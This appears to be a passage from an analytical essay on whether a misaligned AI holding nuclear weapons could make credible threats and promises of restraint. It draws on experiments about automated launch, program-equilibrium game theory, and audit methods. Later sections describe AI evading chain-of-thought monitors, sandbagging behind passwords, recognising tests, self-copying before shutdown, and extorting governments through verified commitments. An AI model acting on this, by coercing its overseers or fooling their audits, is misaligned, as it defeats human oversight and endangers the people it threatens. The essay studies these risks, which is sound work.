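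Study 2, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 respondents, used milder wording. Because a real system might allow a human override, it left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Almost all the main results held, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. The possibility of an override may have weakened the threat, though a difference between two separate samples is not strong evidence of that.

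Study 3 tested 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, using the milder wording. Because the sample was small, each MP read both the automated and non-automated versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and did not rate accidents as significantly more likely with automation.

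| Effect of automation | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | +12.3 points | Higher | No significant change |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant change | About 9 points higher |

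The MPs became more willing to back down but did not think a strike more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it as they might with Putin. If so, some may have preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters because the automated threat was unprecedented.

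In these studies, the MPs come closest to a government deciding how to respond to an AI. If their uncertainty explains the result, it might also make the AI's assurance less credible, because a politician who is unsure what a machine will do after a refusal has similar reason to be unsure what it will do after compliance.

### Fear of accidents

The question about accidental use roughly measures part of q, because it concerns a strike on a target that has done what the coercer wanted. In Study 1, automation raised this part of q slightly more than it raised p, the perceived chance of a strike after refusal. Under the decision rule, the case for complying depends on p − q, so automation should not have made compliance more attractive.

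With the earlier losses of 100 for a strike and 20 for a concession, and with p at 0.25 and q at 0.1, complying reduces the expected loss from a strike by 15. This is less than the 20 lost by conceding, so the government should refuse. If automation raised only p, by 12.3 points, complying would reduce the expected loss by about 27, and the government should comply. But if automation also raises q by 13 points, the reduction is only about 14, and the government should refuse. In this example, the assurance dilemma cancels out the gain from a stronger threat.

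Yet respondents in Study 1 became more willing to back down. They may have paid more attention to the threat than to the difference between p and q. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of an accident could encourage a target to back down. This makes sense if backing down ends the danger, for instance because Russia would switch the system off after the crisis. If the system stays on either way, the risk of an accident gives the target no reason to back down.

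An AI that kept its weapons ready after getting what it wanted would be in that position. It could promise to switch off the automatic system once the government complied, but the government would have to verify that promise too.

The fear of accidents has some basis. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. A system like the one in the experiment, which launches on a warning alone, would have no person to make that judgment. Perimeter's published logic was better protected against this kind of error because it required signs of an actual explosion and a loss of communication with the leadership.

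Keeping a human in the system would not remove the risk. People tend to trust computers too much, so the next officer in Petrov's position might accept the machine's warning. Automated systems can also act too quickly for anyone to correct them, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading erased about a trillion dollars in stock market value within minutes. Hackers could also cause a launch that the system's owner never wanted, so even a sincere promise of restraint would be only as reliable as the launch system's security.

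The MPs were less worried about accidents than the public was. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more confidence that a country would test such a system before using it. An AI facing officials like them might therefore lose less in q by automating its threat, but it might also gain nothing in p.

### What the respondents already knew

In both versions of the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the launch system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz included these confirmations to compare two strong threats, and left uncertainty about the system for future research. Their results therefore apply to people who already have verification, which a government facing an AI might be unable to get.

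In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article on the same experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that verifying an automated launch system would be "extremely challenging". States would be unlikely to share its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, a state also has reason to claim falsely that it has automated its weapons. Spies, intercepted messages or a leader's record of telling the truth about such systems might help other states judge whether such a claim is true.

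They also argue that a threat can work without full belief, because even a modest chance that the system is real might worry a government enough to consider backing down. If the effect in Study 1 grew in proportion to belief, a government that saw a 50% chance that the system was on would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about six points instead of 12.3. Schwartz and Horowitz describe even the full effects as "meaningful but modest".

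The uncertainty that helps an AI to threaten would make its promise of restraint less effective. A government that is unsure whether an automated threat is real still has something to fear if it refuses, but when it is unsure whether an automated restraint is real, it has something to fear if it complies.

Keeping source code secret also makes an AI's promises harder to verify. An AI could show its code to prove that it would hold back, but if the same code controlled the launch, a government that read it might find a way to disable the weapons and stop taking the threat seriously. The AI would do better to put the restraint in separate code, which it could reveal while keeping the launch code secret. But then the government would have to be sure that no hidden part of the launch system could bypass the restraint. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a treaty banning automated launch, though they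 think compliance might similarly be impossible to verify.

### A fixed rule and an agent that can change it

Perimeter was a rules-based system, in which engineers specify the conditions in advance. A machine-learning system infers patterns from training data, and even its developers may not understand how it reaches a decision. It would also have very little data on nuclear war to learn from. The Estonian scenario attributed the launch to "artificial intelligence systems" but gave them a simple trigger, so respondents were reacting to something much closer to a fixed rule than to an AI with its own aims.

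The argument for automation depends on the computer being indifferent to the consequences of a launch. A misaligned AI would have goals and could foresee how a launch would affect them. If it could rewrite its launch rule, it would only appear to be bound by it. The government could try to talk it out of a strike, which nobody can do with a fixed rule. The AI could also drop a rule of restraint that no longer suited it.

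The AI could get around a ban on "unprovoked" launches without changing the wording if it could decide what the words meant. For example, it might treat a late delivery of hardware as a refusal. Kahn's criminal code for the Soviet Union would have had the same weakness, because a computer enforcing a long list of prohibitions has to interpret what the other side is doing.

The AI could hand control to a simpler device that it could not alter, like the automatic devices Leskelä considered. Such a device would be most reliable if its rule depended on something a sensor can detect, such as the explosions Perimeter was designed to detect. Many of an AI's demands would instead depend on things a sensor cannot easily detect, such as whether a government has given up all plans to switch the AI off. Someone would have to judge whether such a demand had been met, and if the AI did so, the government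 would still be relying on the AI's discretion.

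## Programs that commit by reading each other's code

A launch rule tied to a sensor is hard to bend, but it can respond only to what the sensor detects. Game theorists have studied a more flexible commitment, in which a program reads the other side's program and chooses its move accordingly. An AI might use such a program to promise restraint towards anyone whose own restraint it could check. The results are mathematical and mostly concern programs dealing with other programs, not with governments.

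### Why both sides attack

Suppose two sides each decide once whether to hold back or attack, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives side A's payoff first. The numbers come from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), which calls the moves cooperating and defecting.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
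| A attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. A does better by attacking in either case, and so does B, so both attack and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Fearon's gunslingers are in a similar position, but an AI with nothing to gain from striking a compliant government would be playing a different game.

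In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code, and usually its own, then outputs a move, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by switching programs while the other's stayed the same.

### Holding back only against a copy

In his 2004 paper on program equilibrium, Moshe Tennenholtz used a program that compares the other side's code with its own, holds back if the two are identical, and attacks otherwise. When both players submit this program, both programs hold back and each player gets 3. If A switches to any other program, such as one that always attacks, B's program finds a mismatch and attacks, so A gets at most 1. Peace is therefore stable even though the players meet only once and nobody enforces the bargain.

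Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s, before Tennenholtz's paper. They also explain that it is brittle, because if two people wrote the same rule in slightly different ways, their programs would attack each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but then people would have to decide in advance exactly which programs belong on it.

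Being able to read code makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual attack is also an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always attacks, the other can do no better than attack as well.

### Holding back when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back against it. If FairBot finds a proof, it holds back. Otherwise, it attacks. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, no program can attack FairBot while FairBot holds back.

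The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will hold back only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a more realistic version called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", which checks only proofs up to a fixed length. Over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. About 95 per cent guessed that neither would find a proof and both would attack.

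Both hold back if the length limit is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself.

If there is a proof that FairBot holds back against FairBot, FairBot will find it and hold back. The proof system can prove this if-then claim from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that FairBot holds back against FairBot, so both programs find the proof and hold back.

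Critch and colleagues describe how the underlying proof, which may look circular, avoids an endless regress. It uses a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "If the programs verify this sentence, they will both hold back." If the programs could verify that sentence, they could also verify that both will hold back, and verifying this would make them do so. The sentence is therefore true. This argument can itself be written out as a formal verification of the sentence, so the programs do hold back.

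Unlike Tennenholtz's program, FairBot can hold back against a program whose code differs from its own. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still hold back against each other, and within limits they can even use different proof systems. But the other program's restraint has to be provable. If its code is too tangled for DupocBot to prove restraint within its limit on proof length, DupocBot attacks, even if the other program would have held back.

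### Rules that do the opposite of what they seem to

Someone can read a program's rule and still not know what it will do. Critch and colleagues also studied CupodBot, or "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", which holds back unless it can prove that the other side will attack. It looks friendlier than DupocBot, and it never attacks a program that holds back against it. Yet two CupodBots attack each other if the limit on proof length is large enough. Löb's theorem applies here as well, because a proof that they will attack would cause them to attack.

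CupodBot is also easy to exploit if it cannot search far enough. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CupodBot that checks only proofs of up to ten characters. Against a program that always attacks, it finds no proof that the program will attack, because even that simple proof takes more than ten characters. It therefore holds back and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defend itself.

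They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for a proof system that treats the two moves as interchangeable labels. Swapping "hold back" and "attack" throughout a proof then gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves when they meet. Since no other program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that attacks. With the payoffs above, the suspicious DupocBot gets 4 and the trusting CupodBot gets 0.

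Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also overturned one of Critch and colleagues' answers, about a program that attacks if it can prove that holding back would lead the other side to attack. The program sounds purely defensive, and Critch and colleagues thought it would obviously hold back against a program that always holds back.

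Löb's theorem leads to the opposite result. In formal logic, "if I hold back, the other side attacks" counts as true whenever I attack. A proof of it would cause the program to attack, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof and attacks a harmless opponent. If specialists can misjudge a program a few lines long, a government should not rely on its first impression of a rule an AI offers.

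Some questions remain open even for very short programs. A program may hold back only because its own search for a proof has failed. DupocBot then has to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof always fits within the same length limit. For those cases, Duclaux and colleagues proved what would follow from each possible answer.

PrudentBot, another program in Barasz and colleagues' paper, attacks any program that would never fight back, which gives it 4 instead of the 3 it would get by holding back. It holds back only if it finds a proof that the other program will hold back against it and a proof that the other program would attack one that always attacks. Two PrudentBots hold back against each other, and so do PrudentBot and FairBot. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot an improvement on FairBot. But such a program would attack a government that had given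 up every means of retaliation.

### Copying what the other program does

A program could also run the other side's program and copy its move. If both did this, neither would ever finish, because each run would start another. Oesterheld's solution is a program that holds back immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other side's program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

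When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level there is a chance of ε that the chain ends, so it is certain to end eventually. The last program holds back, and each earlier one copies the move it simulated, so both programs always hold back. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten levels on average.

The drawback is that the program sometimes holds back against an attacker. An opponent that always attacks gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. If ε is 0.1, the average is 1.3, compared with 3 from peace. Attacking is better than peace only if ε is above 2/3, which is the limit Oesterheld gives for these payoffs.

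He also proved that this program, DupocBot, PrudentBot and a further proof-based program all hold back when they meet one another, as long as PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that its opponent will hold back unconditionally. The players therefore do not need to agree on a method beforehand. Tennenholtz's program, however, attacks all of them.

Simulation has a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, while running the network is straightforward. But a simulated program must not be able to detect that it is in a simulation, or it could show restraint in the simulation and attack in reality. Their programs prevent this by hiding how many levels of simulation they are running inside.

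Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. If ε is 0.1, a program that simulates two opponents starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and each of these starts 1.8 more, so the number can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which makes them stop together. An AI that dealt with several governments at once would also face this problem.

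### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs program equilibria can support, a type of result game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a pair of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and it gives each player at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The theorem restricts which programs players may submit, to exclude those that never finish.

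In the game above, the minimax payoff is 1, because a side that expects an attack can always attack too. The peaceful outcome of 3 each meets both conditions, but so do the outcome of 1 each and a lopsided one in which A always holds back and B attacks two-thirds of the time. In the lopsided outcome, A gets 3 × 1/3 = 1 and B gets 3 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3, or about 3.67. The theorem covers all of these outcomes and gives no reason to expect the fair one of 3 each.

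### How much the other side has to see

All of this assumes that each program can read the other's entire code. Duclaux and colleagues modeled programs that may have less information. Each program receives a set of probabilities about which program it is facing, and these can range from uninformative to certain.

They proved that partial information about an opponent's program can be worthless. Suppose each player can replace any program it might submit with another that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player likes. If neither player randomises over programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both attack.

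For an AI and a government, the one-sided version of the theorem matters more. A player that can make such a switch must choose its best response to the other side, which in this game is to attack, so the other side does better by attacking too. The AI therefore has to reveal enough about itself to rule out every program that would behave differently when it mattered.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran a computer experiment with eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They used payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which rank the outcomes in the same order as 4, 3, 1 and 0. With full transparency, they found equilibria that were peaceful, equilibria that were partly peaceful, and equilibria in which both sides always attack. In every fully peaceful equilibrium, each side chose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every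 population they tried ended in peace.

They then varied transparency and caution. Transparency ran from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knew which program it faced. Each program had a set of opponents it would hold back against, and caution was the minimum probability it had to assign to facing one of them before it held back. With caution at 0.8, both sides always attacked at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully peaceful equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough on one measure of how alike programs are, and 0.07 was enough on another. With caution at 1, only full transparency was enough.

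More transparency therefore sustained more restraint, except in some narrow ranges at low transparency where populations cycled without settling. This finding covers only eight programs and is not a theorem. The sharp threshold also assumes one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces peace, but no single threshold separates peace from attack.

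A transparency of 0.48 is hard to relate to a real inspection. The link between caution and transparency is probably more useful. In this model, very cautious players need to see almost everything, and a government deciding whether to trust a nuclear-armed AI has reason to be very cautious.

### When only the AI can bind itself

A government cannot submit a program, and no AI could read its laws, officials and elections as source code. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could still come close. Two organisations might adopt policies of cooperating with anyone they know will cooperate, and let each other's representatives inspect their rules, culture and staff. They would then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate, which would come true because both had read it.

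They offer this as a conjecture. It also depends on internal policies staying the same, and the American promises to Libya and Iran did not survive changes of government or circumstance. An AI that had read a government's policy would still have to guess what the next government would do.

If only the AI can bind itself, it has no government program to read, so it must move second and respond to what the government actually does. This order fits a coercive demand. Holding back then stands for complying, for example by leaving the AI switched on, and attacking stands for refusing, for example by trying to destroy it. After the government chooses, the AI either strikes or does not. Oesterheld does not consider this case, but his payoffs make it easy to work out.

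Without any commitment, the AI attacks whatever the government does, because it prefers 4 to 3 and 1 to 0. Its threat to attack if the government refuses is therefore believable, but its assurance that it won't attack otherwise is not. The government expects an attack and refuses, so both get 1.

Now suppose the AI visibly commits itself to attack if the government refuses and to hold back if it complies. The government gets 3 by complying and 1 by refusing, so it complies, and both get 3. In this best case for verifiable self-binding, the government does not have to bind itself or trust the AI's good intentions.

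But the AI does not have to promise full restraint. Suppose it commits to attack if the government refuses, and to attack with probability x even if the government complies. Complying then gives the government 3(1 − x) + 0x = 3 − 3x, while refusing still gives it 1, so the government is no worse off complying as long as x is at most 2/3. If the government complies, the AI gets 3(1 − x) + 4x = 3 + x.

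| Chance of attack after compliance (x) | Government's payoff if it complies | Government's payoff if it refuses | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 3.67, if the government still complies |
| 1 (no commitment) | 0 | 1 | 1, because the government refuses |

At x = 2/3 the government is indifferent, so the AI would choose a slightly lower x. It would bind itself just enough to make compliance worthwhile and keep the rest of its freedom. The government would get a completely reliable assurance on poor terms. For each point the AI gains this way, the government loses three.

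An AI would be unlikely to announce a lottery over nuclear strikes, but x can also represent a freedom to make further demands that would leave the government as badly off on average. An AI could prove that it would never strike a government that kept meeting its demands, without disclosing how often it would make them.

The decision rule gives a similar result. If an AI proves that it will strike after a refusal, p rises from 0.4 to 1 and, with the earlier losses of 100 and 20, the limit on q rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A more certain threat gives a government reason to accept a weaker assurance, so an AI could use verified commitment for extortion as well as restraint.

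The folk theorem also allowed this lopsided outcome, but there, both sides had programs, and the government's program could have held out for something better. If a government could commit to refusing any offer except full restraint, the AI would do best to offer x = 0, because it prefers 3 to 1. But a government would find this hard to carry out, because once the AI had fixed x at 0.1, the government would get 2.7 by complying and 1 by refusing.

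The order in which the two sides commit therefore matters. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, drops the usual assumption that both players submit their programs at the same moment. In its example, an AI's program demands everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides disagree. A side does badly against such a program if others can prove that it will yield.

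Having no readable source code could therefore protect a government. Nobody can prove from code that it will give in, so the AI in the example would settle for half. A real AI might not need a proof, though, if it could predict the government's behaviour well enough.

The post also describes a player that refuses to look at the other's commitments until it can make its own, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. A government could try this by declining to inspect an AI's code. But if both sides refuse to look, they can end up locked into incompatible demands. With the payoffs above, refusing would not help the government anyway, because the AI's threat is believable without inspection, and the government would only lose its chance to verify the promise.

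### What a government could check

Even if a government can only read and decide, the comparison between DupocBot and CupodBot suggests that it should refuse unless it has proof of restraint, instead of complying unless it finds evidence of bad faith. A reader with limited abilities is easy to exploit if it trusts by default, as the ten-character CupodBot shows. Critch and colleagues give similar advice to institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to each other.

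The government also wouldn't have to be as clever as the AI. No general method can decide what every possible program will do, and the time a blind search for a proof takes grows exponentially with the proof's length. But Critch and colleagues note that if the search happens to begin with the right proof, it ends in a fraction of a second. An AI that wanted to convince the government could write its constraint in a provable form and hand over the proof with the code, so the government would only have to check the proof.

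Duclaux and colleagues worked in a similar way. Language models wrote most of their roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and nobody had to trust the models, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In principle, a government could accept a proof from a hostile AI for the same reason. This would weaken Leskelä's worry that a less competent reader cannot judge a more competent agent.

People would still have to check that the AI had proved the right thing. Duclaux and colleagues' whole framework rests on ten definitions that a reader has to check, and it concerns games with two moves. A definition of "attack" that covered every way an AI could cause a nuclear explosion would be much harder to write. The proof would also have to be about the program that actually controls the weapons, and modern AI systems are trained networks that nobody can read as they would a short program.

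### Disclosure with conditions

Reading the other side's code may also reveal things that side has good reason to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how this can cause a war. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory without knowing how strong Country 2's army is. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it attacks neither as long as it has to guess.

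A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength to get a better offer. But inspectors who measured its army would also find the weak point, so it keeps them out. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the strong Country 2 goes to war. Both could have avoided the war if Country 2 had been able to show its strength without revealing the weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a program that decides what to reveal and what to do. The program reveals its side's private information only to a program that will do the same and keep to the agreed actions. A side that submits anything else learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting. Any payoffs that some combination of actions can produce are possible in equilibrium, provided each player, whatever its private information,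 gets at least what it could expect while the others were punishing it.

They also give a working program, based on Oesterheld's, that occasionally reveals its secrets and cooperates unconditionally so that the simulations end. This leaves it slightly open to exploitation. By their formula, if the program acts this way 1 per cent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff.

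A nuclear-armed AI would have the same problem as Country 2 if its code also showed how to disable its weapons. It might then refuse inspection even if its promise were sincere. Conditional disclosure would not work as it stands, because the AI would have to read the government's code and find a commitment not to use what the government learned, and the government has no such code.

One of DiGiovanni and Clifton's practical suggestions might get around this. They imagine two AI agents that place copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment. The copies read each other's full code but can report only what the commitments imply, and the environment deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. A government could put an inspection program in such an environment instead of a copy of itself. The program would read all of the AI's code and report only whether the restraint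 held. Unlike a human inspector, it could then be erased, along with any record of what it had read.

Both sides would have to trust the box, and the government would have to trust its own inspection program to interpret the code correctly. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their framework as an ideal. They write that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for it, or able to make the conditional commitments it needs. They add that it is hard for a party to show that the code it has shared is the code that governs its behaviour.

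### Language models as readers

Recent work has tried to bring program games closer to real AI systems by using language models to read the programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, address the problem that a trained network is a long list of numbers that another agent cannot interpret. In their method, each agent's strategy is ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a strategy in response, and improves it using the game's score and tests of whether the code runs. They report that this worked in several standard coordination games and a cooperative grid task. They credit an earlier study by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models in this way.

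This removes much of the brittleness of Tennenholtz's program, since a language model can recognise the same strategy in different words. But it loses FairBot's guarantee. FairBot never holds back against an attacker, because a sound system proves only true statements, whereas a language model can misread the code. The tasks Lin and colleagues describe also reward coordination, so an agent has little reason to write misleading code. An AI that wanted to deceive a government, however, could try many versions of its code until the reader misunderstood one, so the reader's average accuracy would be a poor measure of how safely the government could rely on it.

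Language models could also give a government something closer to a program of its own. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in a program game could be instructions that people write and language models interpret. A government could write down how it would respond to each demand, and an AI could make its restraint depend on that text. But unless the government handed the decision to a machine, its leaders could still ignore what they had written.

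## Audits of constraints trained into a model

Each program in those games contains its rule in readable form, but a trained network does not. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model tends to respond as they want. If they trained a model never to order a strike on a government that had complied, that constraint would be somewhere in the weights, but nobody could find it just by reading them, so outsiders would have to look for it through an audit.

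### Why the weights are not enough

An AI could give a government a complete copy of its weights, which the government could run to see how the model responds to any particular input. But if the model reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 fragments, so nobody could try them all. Nobody could tell just by looking at the weights which messages would lead to a strike, either.

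A constraint could also have a hidden exception. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere built language models that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. An AI might similarly refuse to strike in every situation an auditor tested, but strike in one that nobody had thought to try. In 2022 cryptographers proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, whoever trains the model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible examination would detect.

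A government with the weights could try to prove something about them, interpret what happens inside the model, or test how it behaves.

### Formal proof

For a short program, such as one that blocks a launch order unless two conditions hold, a proof can cover every possible input. Formal verification of neural networks has the same aim. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines it as deciding whether a property of the output holds for every input in a stated region. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the right label for every altered version of an image in which each pixel changes only slightly. A proof covers all of these versions, rather than the single one that a test checks.

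The most common method calculates limits on what each layer of the network can output. These limits can become too loose. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds those two results. The output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which must lie between −2 and 2. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each number adds two ranges of −2 to 2 and gets a range of −4 to 4.

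This estimate never misses a possible output, but it is twice as wide as it should be, and the excess can grow quickly in deeper networks. If the estimate is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can only return "unknown". Better methods track how the numbers depend on each other, or split the problem into smaller cases, though at worst the number of cases grows exponentially.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The largest network in that year's competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. One set of vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 weights, and a sentence classifier had about 4,000. Llama 3.3, the language model used in many auditing experiments, has 70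 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the largest network.

Some tools can handle larger networks, but they give only probabilistic guarantees. Computers also round numbers, so the network that runs on a machine differs slightly from its mathematical description. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a limit can depend on these details.

Besides the problem of size, a government verifying a promise of nuclear restraint would have to describe mathematically every input that means it has complied. Describing all small changes to a photograph is easy, but news of compliance could reach an AI in endless forms, including press reports, intercepted messages and sensor readings. For now, a formal proof could support an AI's promise only if a small program enforced the promise, and the proof would not show whether the network could get around that program.

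### Interpreting a model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must carry much of the same information. Their descriptions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

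Researchers tested whether written descriptions of a model's activations reflected anything the model used. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". A description of its activation at the end of that line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The intervention worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" becoming the most common endings.

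But the descriptions can also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they tend to get the general theme right and specifics wrong, for example by naming a king whom the text never mentions. Such errors matter for a promise of restraint, because a description might correctly show that an AI is thinking about sparing a government but get the conditions wrong.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this weakness. Given a description, a program picked the matching activation out of 40 in 95.0 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. When the researchers made one claim in each description false, the success rate fell only to 94.9 per cent. The false claim increased the error in the rebuilt activation by only 0.06 degrees, while using the description of a different activation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A good reconstruction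 therefore shows that a description belongs to an activation, but gives little evidence that each statement in it is true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judged each claim separately, partly by using artificial scenarios in which the researchers knew exactly what every activation contained. Nobody would have that knowledge of a nuclear-armed AI's activations.

### Testing behaviour

Auditors can also put a model in many situations and watch what it does. Suppose a model would break its promise in one situation in a thousand. If auditors tried 3,000 situations at random, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no violation. But this assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will face, and that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

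A model may also pass an audit because it doesn't notice an opportunity to break the constraint. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios in which a model had a task and could weaken some control over itself, though it didn't need to. In one scenario, the model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero for this violation, but the transcripts showed that they never considered it because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their zero scores were not evidence of restraint, and a more capable model might notice the interruption.

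Models can also recognise tests. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Their descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, but one would expect this pattern if the descriptions reflected real suspicion.

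An AI that recognises a test could show restraint only during that test. Realistic tests of nuclear restraint would be especially hard to design, because the AI could check whether the weapons and the government's concession were real.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Auditors can read it for signs that a model suspects it is being tested or plans to deceive them. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, called the change "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

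OpenAI's most worrying results came from tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra was better aligned than Sol. The results therefore show an ability to evade monitors more than an inclination to do so. A government facing a misaligned AI would have to assume the inclination, so its concern would be the AI's ability.

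*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it also ran tests without encouraging evasion, and that its standard evaluations showed a decline. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending its design until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

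### A game with a planted objective

Researchers need models whose hidden objectives they already know to measure how well audits work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it to conceal this objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to find it.

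*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replica that other researchers built using Llama 3.3. They trained it on invented documents and examples of the behaviour they wanted, then trained it not to disclose what it had learned. The replica ended up with dozens of related behaviours that all served the same hidden goal.

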